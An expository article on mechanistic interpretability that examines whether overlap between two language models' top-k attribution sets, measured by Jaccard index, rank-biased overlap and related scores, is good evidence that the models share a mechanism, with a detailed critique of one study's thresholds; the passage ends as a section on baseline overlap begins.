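# Top-k attribution overlap as evidence that two models share a mechanism

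## What top-k attribution sets are and what they are used to claim

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding out what its internal parts do. They often begin by scoring each part for its importance to a particular behaviour, then keep the k highest-scoring parts, where k might be 10 or 50. When two models yield largely the same list, researchers may conclude that both produce the behaviour in the same way. The question here is how well the lists support that conclusion.

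*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the claim. It studies what language models do when a prompt contradicts facts they learned in training, for instance with the sentence "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". It compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are the same models after further training to follow users' requests. The base models went along with a terse false statement in 65 to 87% of cases, and the tuned models did so in 22 to 37%. The lists of important parts changed much less. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each base model and its tuned version had a Jaccard index, J, of 0.67 to 0.82. J is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either, so eight or nine of the ten heads were the same. The paper concludes that tuning strengthens or weakens the same heads rather than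 replacing them, and that tools calibrated on a base model should therefore work on its tuned version. The researchers also ran experiments that disabled the heads, but the rule they had fixed in advance used overlap to decide between "same heads" and "new heads", counting values above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low.

### The parts that get scores

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, in which each token position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers in order. Every layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Each head and each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. An attention head carries information from one position to another; one simple kind always carries it from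 the token just before the current one. An MLP block works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons, each producing a single number.

Because all outputs go into the same stream, any part can influence any later part. An edge is a connection from the output of one part to the input of a later one. Some researchers also score learned features, which are patterns of activity that a second, separately trained network extracts from the first. Here, "component" means any head, block, neuron, feature or edge.

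The number of components in a model depends greatly on which kind is counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards. A claim that two models share their top components is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of component was ranked and how many there were.

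### Ablation and activation patching

A blunt way to test whether a component matters is to disable it, which researchers call ablation. They replace its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) and check how the model's performance suffers. Zeros can lie well outside the values a network normally produces, so a model may fail under zero ablation even when the component was unimportant.

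Ablation also combines everything a component does into one score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A component might matter here because it registers that the text is in English, that the sentence is about a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Activation patching separates these. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's output with the saved value from the Louvre run. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark, and the size of the movement is its score. The experimenter repeats this for each component.

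A patching score reflects only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other is about Joe Biden, patching finds components that deal with who the leader is, but misses those that only represent that the answer should be a country. So two models' top-k sets are comparable only if both models are given prompt pairs with the same contrast.

The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these tests can disagree. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so both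 appear unimportant. Real models contain such backup heads. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves the original head with a much smaller but still detectable score and can be enough to drop it from a top ten.

### The gradient shortcut

Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component. For a few hundred heads this is tolerable; for tens of thousands of edges over a thousand prompts it mostly is not. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore estimated the effect of patching every edge at once, with two forward runs and one backward pass. A backward pass computes gradients: for each internal value, how fast the output measure would change if that value changed a little. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge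 from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean input $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input, $L$ is a loss that rises as the behaviour deteriorates, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of $v$. In words, the score is the change in the message times the sensitivity of the result to that message. If the message were a single number that went from 2 to 5, and the loss rose by 0.1 per unit, the estimate would be 0.3. One then sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k. The same approximation works for heads and other nodes, and the head scores of Pandere and colleagues also come from gradients.

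EAP's estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean input, but often it doesn't. If the loss is flat at the clean input and steep a little further on, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though patching it would have a large effect. EAP fails completely with the KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal model's. Before any patching, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and EAP cannot rank the edges.

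Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy called integrated gradients. Instead of one gradient at the clean input, they average gradients at several points on the straight line between the corrupted input $s'$ and the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the inputs in numerical form, since sentences cannot be blended as text, and $k$ only counts the steps. With $m = 1$, the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$, which takes roughly five times as much computation as EAP, and called the method EAP-IG.

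These approximations vary in how well they match true patching scores. Syed and colleagues found that plain EAP matched them rather weakly on a small model that completes Python documentation ($R^2$ = 0.27) and estimated effects at about twice their real size. EAP-IG did better on GPT-2 small, where its scores correlated above 0.8 with true patching on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried. It ranked the full set of edges no better than EAP did, but it generally agreed more with true patching on the top 50 or fewer. Top-k sets depend only on the highest-ranked components, where agreement can be quite high. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, gradient estimates and full patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so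 most of the disagreement must be among heads with little effect.

That check does not justify trusting attribution patching in general. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced the main error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. The straight-line estimate ignores curvature, which was 2 to 66 times larger for the whole network than for the patched component alone. The two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component does not reveal whether its score is sound. Their correction needs one more backward pass, and a five-step version cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at that size in their set-up. Still, gradient methods were among the best at locating the components that matter for a task on the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), along with methods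 that use optimisation to learn which components to keep.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A top-k set lists the k components that score highest when each is scored individually. This doesn't guarantee that the components can produce any of the behaviour together. Researchers make a stronger claim when they propose a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections meant to be sufficient for the behaviour. They test the claim by disabling everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, which is called faithfulness.

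Hanna and colleagues, for example, run the model on a clean input such as "The keys on the cabinet", but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is faithful. To compare tasks, they rescale the result as $(c - b')/(b - b')$, where $c$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the full model's performance on clean inputs, and $b'$ is its performance on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and a value of 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted inputs. They looked for circuits that contain 1 or 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance.

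The highest-scoring edges may not form a working circuit. On this same agreement task, EAP selected many heads without selecting any edge that led into them, so those heads received only corrupted input and were useless. After Hanna and colleagues pruned these dead ends, the 100-edge and 200-edge sets were empty. If two models shared every edge in sets like these, the overlap would show which edges score highly in both but would not identify a mechanism in either. Hanna and colleagues conclude more broadly that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

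### What "the same mechanism" can mean

A standard kind of test gives a model a sentence that stops just before a name, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The same head, say head 5 of layer 9, could score highest in two models but copy "Mary" to the output in one and suppress "John" in the other. Their top-k sets would agree on this head even though it does different work in each model. In a third model, a head in another layer could do the copying. Its top-k set would then disagree with the first model's, even though both models solve the problem by copying the name.

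The claim that two models share a mechanism can mean at least three things. Shared location means that the same components matter in both models. Shared role means that each of these components also has the same causal effect in both, receiving the same kind of information and passing on the same kind of result. Shared algorithm means that both models carry out the same steps, wherever in the network those steps take place. Shared role implies shared location, but shared algorithm does not, and shared location implies neither of the others. An overlap score measures only shared location, while people usually want to draw conclusions about role or algorithm. For example, moving a steering tool from a base model to its tuned version needs the heads to respond similarly when the tool acts on them.

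Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested two of these claims separately in their study of how a model tracks which object is in which box. They asked whether the same circuit was present after fine-tuning, then ran other experiments to test whether its parts still had the same function. In those experiments, they changed one piece of information at a time, such as a box's label or its position in the text, and identified the heads that carried it. The answer to both questions was yes, though the two answers could have differed.

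When two models are trained separately, "the same component" may have no clear meaning. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model handle noun phrases. If the researcher trained the model again from a different random start, they would have no reason to expect the same two heads to handle noun phrases. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 2 is no closer to head 1 than to head 4. The head's layer and several of its other properties are not arbitrary.

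In the underlying paper, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond:

- function: they meet the same functional criteria, for instance that knocking them out has similar effects;
- development: they appear at similar points in training;
- position: they sit at a similar depth, in absolute terms or relative to the size of the model;
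- relations: they connect in similar ways to other components;
- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights.

Trott treats function as the minimal standard. A Jaccard index over numbered heads is stricter than even his position criterion, because it gives no credit when a head's counterpart is one place over in the same layer. Heads can also meet one criterion and not another. Trott tracked heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of Pythia, an open family of language models, using four model sizes and nine random starts for each. The heads emerged at strikingly similar times, around training step 1,000, but their positions varied considerably more, so whether these models "have the same heads" depends on the criterion. He measured only where the heads attend, which isn't enough to show what they do.

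*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines what it means for two models to share an algorithm, which it calls interpretive equivalence. An interpretation describes the steps by which a model performs a task, and its implementations are all the networks that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This definition is attractive because one can test for equivalence without writing down either interpretation.

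To run the test, one disturbs components outside each model's circuit, which produces variants that should still follow the same algorithm. One then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear transformation turns one into the other with less error. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If a model is closer to its own variant in $s$ of the $2n$ comparisons over $n$ rounds, the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is $1 - |s/n - 1|$. When the two models are indistinguishable, this happens in half the comparisons, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. When each model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

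The first test of this method used known mechanisms, with a hundred networks for each of six hand-written algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 models and Pythia models formed two groups, with average congruity of 0.73 and 0.92 within the groups and 0.13 between them. This matches earlier circuit studies, except that two pairs across the families scored higher than expected for no clear reason. The method requires a known circuit, because otherwise one would not know which components are safe to disturb. But it can compare models of quite different sizes, for which an overlap of numbered heads is not defined.

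Sun and Toneva also stress, following earlier work, that several circuits can carry out the same algorithm and that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions. This makes it hard to infer the algorithm from the locations.

### The inference, premise by premise

Inferring a shared mechanism from strong overlap between two models' top-k sets requires at least the following premises.

1. The overlap is not an artefact of k, or of some other detail in how the sets were drawn up. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, had two models with a J of 0.67 for their top ten heads. Many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, J fell to 0.03.
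2. The overlap exceeds what one would see if the mechanisms were not shared. Two random draws already overlap a little, and real components are not random draws: Li and Subramani found that, within one model, circuits for unrelated tasks have most of their heads and MLP blocks in common.
3. The rankings are repeatable. A second run on the same model, with other prompts or another scoring method, should give nearly the same set. If a model's list barely agrees with itself, its agreement with another model's list is hard to interpret.
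4. Components correspond across the two models, so that "layer 9, head 5" picks out counterparts and not two unrelated heads with the same number.
5. A shared component does the same job in both models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found three of the top five heads in common among three fine-tuned models and say explicitly that this does not establish identical computations.

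The number of premises needed depends on the conclusion. Without the premise about the components' jobs, the others support shared location at most. Adding it supports shared role, but only for the components in both sets. Shared algorithm also requires faithfulness, meaning that those components account for most of the behaviour. A J of 0.67 for two top tens leaves two heads in each list unmatched and does not cover the hundreds of components outside the lists. If the unmatched components carry out the decisive step, the models may use different methods despite sharing the preliminary steps.

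Much of the evidence about top-k sets, including Li and Subramani's finding, comes from comparing tasks or inputs within one model. The premise about correspondence holds trivially there, because each head is its own counterpart. Comparisons between two models have all the same problems, and they also require a correspondence between the models' heads. Evidence against an inference within one model therefore also counts against it for two models, but evidence in its favor does not automatically carry over.

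People also infer from low overlap that two models use different mechanisms. This inference needs its own support, because it assumes that a mechanism corresponds to only one set of components and that the procedure would have found that set. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted circuits for one copying task several times from the same model, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits looked different but appeared to do the same computation when tested. This comparison is also within single models, but if circuits from one model can differ this much, a low score between two models is weak evidence that they work differently. A difference in circuit size can also keep J low. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in their base model and one of 175 heads in each of two fine-tuned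 versions, which contained roughly all of the original. Even if a larger circuit contained all 72 heads, its J with the original would be only 72/175, or 0.41.

### The case for using overlap

Researchers use overlap, despite the many premises the inference requires, partly because it is easy to compute. Once they have the gradients, they can compare two models by sorting two lists. They don't need labels for what the components do, a theory of the task, or a way to insert activations from one model into another. The method works on models with tens of billions of parameters, and researchers can run it on every new version of a model. Few other methods are as good for deciding where to look first.

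The better argument is that a fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model. Its head 5 in layer 9 is the base model's head 5 in layer 9 after some adjustment, so matching components between the two models is not much of a problem. And if the base model already has a working computation, gradient-based training will probably adjust it in place rather than dismantle it and rebuild it elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues supply the best evidence for this. They tested the 72-head circuit from Llama-7B, unchanged, in three fine-tuned descendants. It recovered 97% of full performance in a model tuned on conversations, and 89% and 88% in two models tuned on arithmetic. Random circuits with the same number of heads had an accuracy of about zero. This is a faithfulness test, so it is stronger evidence than any overlap score, but it shows the kind of situation in which a high overlap would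 have correctly indicated a shared mechanism.

The argument from descent gets weaker as longer and heavier training separates a model from its ancestor, because enough training can evidently move a working computation to different heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the heads that carry the number of the subject ("key" or "keys") to the verb through the original training of several Pythia models. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 did almost all of this early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behaviour itself had settled. Haseeb and Tahir's fine-tuned models had fewer than 400 updates each, far fewer than the 141,000 steps of original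 training between those checkpoints.

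## Overlap scores and the choice of k

The overlap score for two models, even closely related ones, depends on the formula and on k, the length of the two lists. Changing either can move the score across a threshold.

### Comparing two sets

Suppose two models' top-k sets have m components in common. The simplest score is the shared fraction, m/k. The Jaccard index instead divides m by the number of distinct components in the two sets together. The sets have 2k entries between them, but this counts each shared component twice, so there are 2k − m distinct components and

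$$J@k = \frac{m}{2k-m}.$$

With k = 10, J can take these values in the range that usually matters:

| Shared components | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J@10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

At k = 10, the Jaccard index J cannot take any value between 0.54 and 0.67. A threshold of 0.6 therefore requires at least eight shared components out of ten, and a single head can decide whether two models pass. The steps are smaller for longer lists. At k = 50, one more shared component raises J by about 0.03 in this region. For sets of equal size, J and the shared fraction m/k, where m is the number of shared components, can be computed from each other, since m/k = 2J/(1 + J). The two are easy to confuse, but a shared fraction of 0.67 means considerably less overlap than a J of 0.67.

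Neither score depends on the order of components within the lists or on how far below the cutoff an excluded component ranks. With k = 10, a head that ranks tenth in one model and eleventh in the other counts as unshared, just as it would if it ranked five-hundredth in the other.

When the sets differ in size, J cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. Some researchers therefore divide m by the size of the smaller set, a score called intersection over minimum. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare how one language model detects two kinds of arithmetic error, a wrong sum and a wrong final answer. The circuits for detecting these errors had 245 and 53 edges and shared 49. Intersection over minimum is 49/53, or 0.92, while J is 49/249, or 0.20. Both scores are correct, because the large circuit contains almost all of the small circuit's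 edges and 196 others.

Both circuits came from the same model, and part of the difference in their size came from the selection rule. The large circuit contained edges found for at least five of eight prompt templates, and the small one only edges found for all eight. Intersection over minimum avoids penalising such differences, but it is too generous to very large circuits, because a "circuit" made of the whole model would score 1 against any other. Bertolazzi and colleagues got better evidence than either score by running the 49 shared edges as a circuit of their own, which had a faithfulness of about 79% on one kind of error and 82% on the other.

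### Comparing two rankings

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, takes order into account. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may have only some items in common and whose first few places matter most. At every depth d, one computes the shared fraction of the two top-d lists, $A_d$, and then takes a weighted average:

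$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d .$$

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decline with depth. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the total weight, and disagreements far down the list hardly affect the score. If two rankings are identical except that the first two items are swapped, only $A_1$ changes, from 1 to 0, and RBO is 0.9. With p = 0.5, the same swap gives an RBO of 0.5. The choice of p is as arbitrary as the choice of k and has much the same effect, except that p reduces the weights gradually instead of cutting the list off at a fixed depth.

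Kendall's tau is the number of component pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. As Corsi and Urbano (2024) note in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, it needs two rankings of the same items, so it suits full rankings better than top-k lists. But in a full ranking, every pair counts equally. A model with 600 heads has about 180,000 pairs, and only some 6,000 of them include one of its top ten heads, so tau mostly reflects the order of heads that do very little.

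These scores can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Pandere and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In each family, the ten highest-scoring edges of the two versions had a J of 0.67. RBO with p = 0.9 was 0.83 for Llama and Gemma but only 0.53 for Qwen, which implies that Qwen's edges changed places near the top of the list. By Kendall's tau over all edges, however, Qwen changed the least, with a score of 0.70 compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the other two.

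The way ties are broken can change the overlap score under any of the formulas. In one comparison by Sheng and Fu, each head's score was a count of connections, so many heads tied. The original rule ordered tied heads by number, and the numbering is the same in both models. Breaking ties randomly instead cut J from 0.67 to 0.03. Corsi and Urbano describe the same problem in search results, where software that breaks ties by document number inflates similarity because it puts tied documents in the same order on both lists.

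They develop three versions of RBO that handle ties differently. One of them, meant for comparing a ranking with a reference ranking, averages over all possible orders of the tied items, using a formula that avoids listing every order. If three heads tie for the last two places, each counts as two-thirds present. The expected shared fraction is the product of each item's presence in the two lists, summed over all items and divided by k. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report their tie-breaking rule, scoring rule, cut and random baseline.

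### The thresholds in *Rewired or Gated?*

Pandere and colleagues call it "gating" when tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads, and "rewiring" when new heads take over. They infer gating if head overlap is above 0.6 and rewiring if it is below 0.3. They use edge overlap only to divide gating cases into "strict gating" (high edge overlap) and "rewired edges" (low edge overlap). The rule doesn't classify values between 0.3 and 0.6, which at k = 10 correspond to five, six or seven shared heads.

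The base models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The prompts, 764 for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, were mostly about athletes and their sports. Each prompt had a true answer and a false answer, both single tokens, so the difference between the model's scores for the two was a clean target. A head scored highly if a small change in its output would move the model between the two answers. Context heads push towards the prompt's answer, and memory heads push towards the remembered answer.

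When the prompt contained a one-sentence falsehood, the base and tuned versions of Llama shared eight of their top ten heads, and those of Qwen and Gemma shared nine. All three models passed the threshold by one or two heads. At k = 20, J stayed at 0.67 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma, but Qwen's J fell to 0.54, in the middle band.

Qwen is also a close call when the heads are split by role. Its two versions shared eight of the top ten context heads but only seven of the top ten memory heads, giving 0.67 and 0.54. The paper's final verdict uses the average, a J of 0.60. One fewer shared head on either list would have lowered that average to about 0.54. None of this makes rewiring likely, since no value for heads comes near 0.3 and a hypergeometric test rules out coincidence. But lists of ten are too short to separate "high" overlap from "ambiguous" reliably.

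The researchers repeated the comparison with the false claim spelled out over several sentences. Both base and tuned models then agreed with it in 88 to 100% of cases. The top-ten overlaps were 0.67 for Llama, 1.00 for Qwen and 0.67 for Gemma. Gemma's two versions shared fewer top heads when their behaviour differed by half a percentage point than when it differed by 50 points. This is compatible with gating, which changes the strength of heads but not which heads are on the list. It also means one could not have inferred from J whether tuning had changed the behaviour.

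For edges, the paper bases its verdict on the top 50, and an appendix gives J at other cut-offs:

| Edges in each list | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| k = 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| k = 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| k = 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| k = 1000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

At k = 10, all three model families have high overlap. At k = 50, only Llama does, and the paper labels it strict gating and the other two ambiguous. Llama's label depends on one edge. Its two lists share 38 of 50 edges, so their Jaccard overlap, J, is 38/62, or 0.613, which is above the 0.60 threshold. With 37 shared edges, J would have been 0.587. At k = 20, Llama's lists share 15 edges and J is exactly 0.60, which is not above the threshold.

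The appendix table's caption describes the values at k = 1000 as low for all three families, but they range from 0.35 to 0.47, which is in the middle band under the paper's own rule. It also isn't obvious that they should count as low. A J of 0.35 at k = 1000 means that about 520 of the top 1,000 edges are the same, in graphs with 87,000 to 390,000 edges. Pandere and colleagues take the variation as a reason to fix k in advance. This stops researchers from choosing whichever k suits them, but it is no reason to think that 50 is the right number.

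The paper also concludes that edges overlap less than heads do, in line with earlier work on arithmetic. But it compares the top 10 of a few hundred heads with the top 50 of at least 87,000 edges. When both lists have ten entries, heads and edges overlap equally in Llama, and their overlaps differ by one component in Qwen and Gemma. The conclusion may still be right, but using a different k for heads and edges could produce much of the gap.

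The ablations are better evidence. In each of the six models, Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages and measured how often the model still followed the false prompt. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of the network. Replacing the random sets changed the rate by between −0.03 and +0.02 on average. Replacing the selected heads lowered it by 0.31 in base Llama, 0.41 in base Qwen and 0.83 in base Gemma, in each case a larger change than any random set produced.

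The drops were smaller in the tuned models, at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.34, which the paper attributes to those models' low initial rates. The proportions support this explanation, since disabling the heads removed about 46, 64 and 95% of prompt-following in the base models and about 38, 55 and 92% in the tuned ones. Memory heads had weaker effects, which in both versions of Llama did not exceed the effect of the most extreme random set.

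The rate moved in the predicted direction in all 36 combinations of six interventions and six models. The paper puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 2³⁶, which assumes the results are independent. They aren't quite, because several interventions act on the same heads in the same model. Even so, this is good evidence that the top-ranked heads matter in both the base and tuned versions and affect the rate in the same direction. It does not establish that a base model's head would work inside the tuned model, and the paper leaves cross-model activation patching to future work. Its expectation that steering tools will carry over is also untested.

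### Where to cut the list

A fixed k is easy to report, but it selects a different share of each model. Ten components are 4% of a model with 234 heads and MLP blocks and less than 1% of one with 1,188. Taking a fixed percentage corrects for this. Li and Subramani, whose models span that range, kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of components for each prompt. In their smallest model, the top 1% is two components, so J can only be 0, 0.33 or 1. The top 1% of MLP neurons is more than 2,000 neurons. They then kept only the components that appeared for a given share of the prompts, usually half, so the final sets could still differ in size.

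Neither rule accounts for how concentrated the importance is. If five heads account for nearly all of the effect, the top ten will include five that barely matter, selected largely by noise in the scores. Cutting by cumulative attribution mass addresses this by adding up the absolute scores from the largest down and stopping at a chosen share of the total, say 80%. With scores of 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, this keeps two components, and with five scores of 20 it keeps four. The sum is meaningful only if the components' effects are roughly additive, which they aren't when one head can stand in for another.

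The last option is to keep the smallest set that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. For each prompt template, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the fewest top edges that brought faithfulness to between 99% and 101%. They needed between 100 and 900 edges, depending on the model, template and error. This method has an advantage over picking a round number because it ties the length of the list to the model's behavior, but the researcher still has to choose the level of faithfulness.

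*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of k can matter when comparing two models. Both started as GPT-2 small and were trained further on the same billion tokens. One was trained normally, and the other also had adversarial training, which uses inputs with small disturbances chosen to cause errors. Both completed over 99% of sentences like the one about Mary and John correctly. Elimadi then added edges in order of their scores until each model's circuit reached a given faithfulness.

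| Faithfulness reached | Normal training | Adversarial training | Highest possible J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges | 1.00 |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges | 0.25 |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges | 0.125 |

The last column is the smaller size divided by the larger. Elimadi did not compute overlaps, but at 95%, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, J would have been 0.125, which is low by Pandere and colleagues' thresholds. The edge counts come from a coarse grid, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The size gap seems reliable because it appeared in all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and again with a second training corpus.

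Cumulative mass gave a much smaller difference between the same two models. Reaching 90% of the attribution took 343 learned features in the normal model and 276 in the other, so J could be at most 0.80, assuming the features could be matched between models. When set sizes differ this much, J should be reported with both sizes and the intersection divided by the smaller size, or with a second comparison at equal k. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the models use different components or one model just needs more components.

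### Signed and absolute scores

A component with a positive attribution score helps the behaviour, and one with a negative score works against it, as some attention heads do when they suppress the correct name. Ranking by signed score lists the strongest helpers, while ranking by absolute score lists the most influential components in either direction.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the *MIB* benchmark ranks edges by signed score when the circuit should perform as well as possible, and by absolute score when it should match the full model, including its faults. They found that absolute ranking can let in too many negative edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. They therefore fill a set proportion of the places with the strongest positive edges and choose the rest by absolute score. The best proportion varied with the model and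 task.

Another drawback of absolute ranking is that a head in both models' top tens counts as shared even if it supports an answer in the base model and opposes it in the tuned one. Pandere and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score but also checked the signs. Among all edges in either top 50, the sign agreed for 61 of 62 in Llama, 65 of 72 in Qwen and 60 of 65 in Gemma, so few of their shared edges can have changed sign.

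The full rankings of heads were more sensitive. In Qwen, the rank correlation between base and tuned heads was 0.65 with signed scores. The paper's main text reports 0.82 to 0.91 across the three families, but with absolute scores. Signs are not fully reliable either. When Nikankin and colleagues resampled the data ten times, 9.1% of edges changed sign in GPT-2 on the name-completion task, and 6.5% did in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions.

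### Overlap as a curve over k

No single cut is clearly right, so one can compute the overlap at many cuts and report them all. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) did this for fifteen levels of cumulative mass in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*. They scored the words of a story twice, by their importance for predicting the next word and for predicting the brain activity of a person reading the story from the language model's internal representations. J was about 0.1 to 0.2 when the sets covered up to 10% of the attribution, and above 0.8 when they covered 98%.

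The two tasks seem to depend on almost entirely different words at the small-set end of that curve and on nearly the same words at the large-set end. Interpreting the curve requires a comparison with random sets of the same sizes, because their overlap also grows with size. The observed overlap was 1.5 to 2 times the random overlap for sets covering up to 80% of the attribution. The study concerns input words and two tasks on the same models, but the procedure would work equally well for heads in two models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) plots J against k for edges and for larger components, though it compares three attribution methods within single models.

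A researcher who wants one number can take the area under the curve, as Proietti and colleagues did, or use RBO, which averages the shared fraction over every depth. The unweighted area counts long lists as much as short ones, even though overlap is high almost automatically in long lists. RBO concentrates its weight on the first few ranks.

The curve is easiest to read when each list contains the shorter ones, as it does when one cuts a single ranking at different points. Methods that search for the best set of a given size don't guarantee this nesting. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports that when a search for important image regions returned six, the top four shared only 43% with the set from a search for four. With sixteen regions, the overlap was 28%. If a method like this chose the components, J could change with k because the search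 found a different solution, even if neither model's ranking had changed.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examine how much k matters across separately trained models. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but differ in other ways. For five datasets, they trained pools of 100 small networks. The networks in a pool differed only in their random starting weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or in all three. They then took pairs of similarly accurate models that gave the same answer to the same input, and computed the fraction of the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of input features that the two models shared.

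The shared fractions varied with k, but the order of the conditions mostly stayed the same, changing only between conditions with similar values. At every k, the top features generally overlapped least between models with different starting weights, and more between models that differed only in data order or dropout. This pattern held for four attribution methods, though the differences were weaker on images than on tabular data. Apicella and colleagues scored inputs rather than internal components, and they state that their results don't support causal claims about the models' mechanisms.

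Their result suggests that it is safer to claim that one pair of models overlaps more than another than to claim that a pair overlaps by more than 0.6. This holds only if the curves of overlap against k don't cross. They do cross in Pandere and colleagues' edge results, where the family with the least overlap is Gemma at k = 20 and Qwen at k = 50.

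## How much overlap to expect without a shared mechanism

A Jaccard index (J) of 0.67 between two models' top-k sets is evidence of a shared mechanism only if J would usually be lower without one. How much lower depends on the alternative explanation. Researchers usually compare J with chance overlap, the overlap expected between two sets drawn at random from the same list of components. Reference overlap, measured where the mechanism is not shared, for example between unrelated tasks, is a more demanding baseline, because J can be far above chance overlap without exceeding reference overlap.

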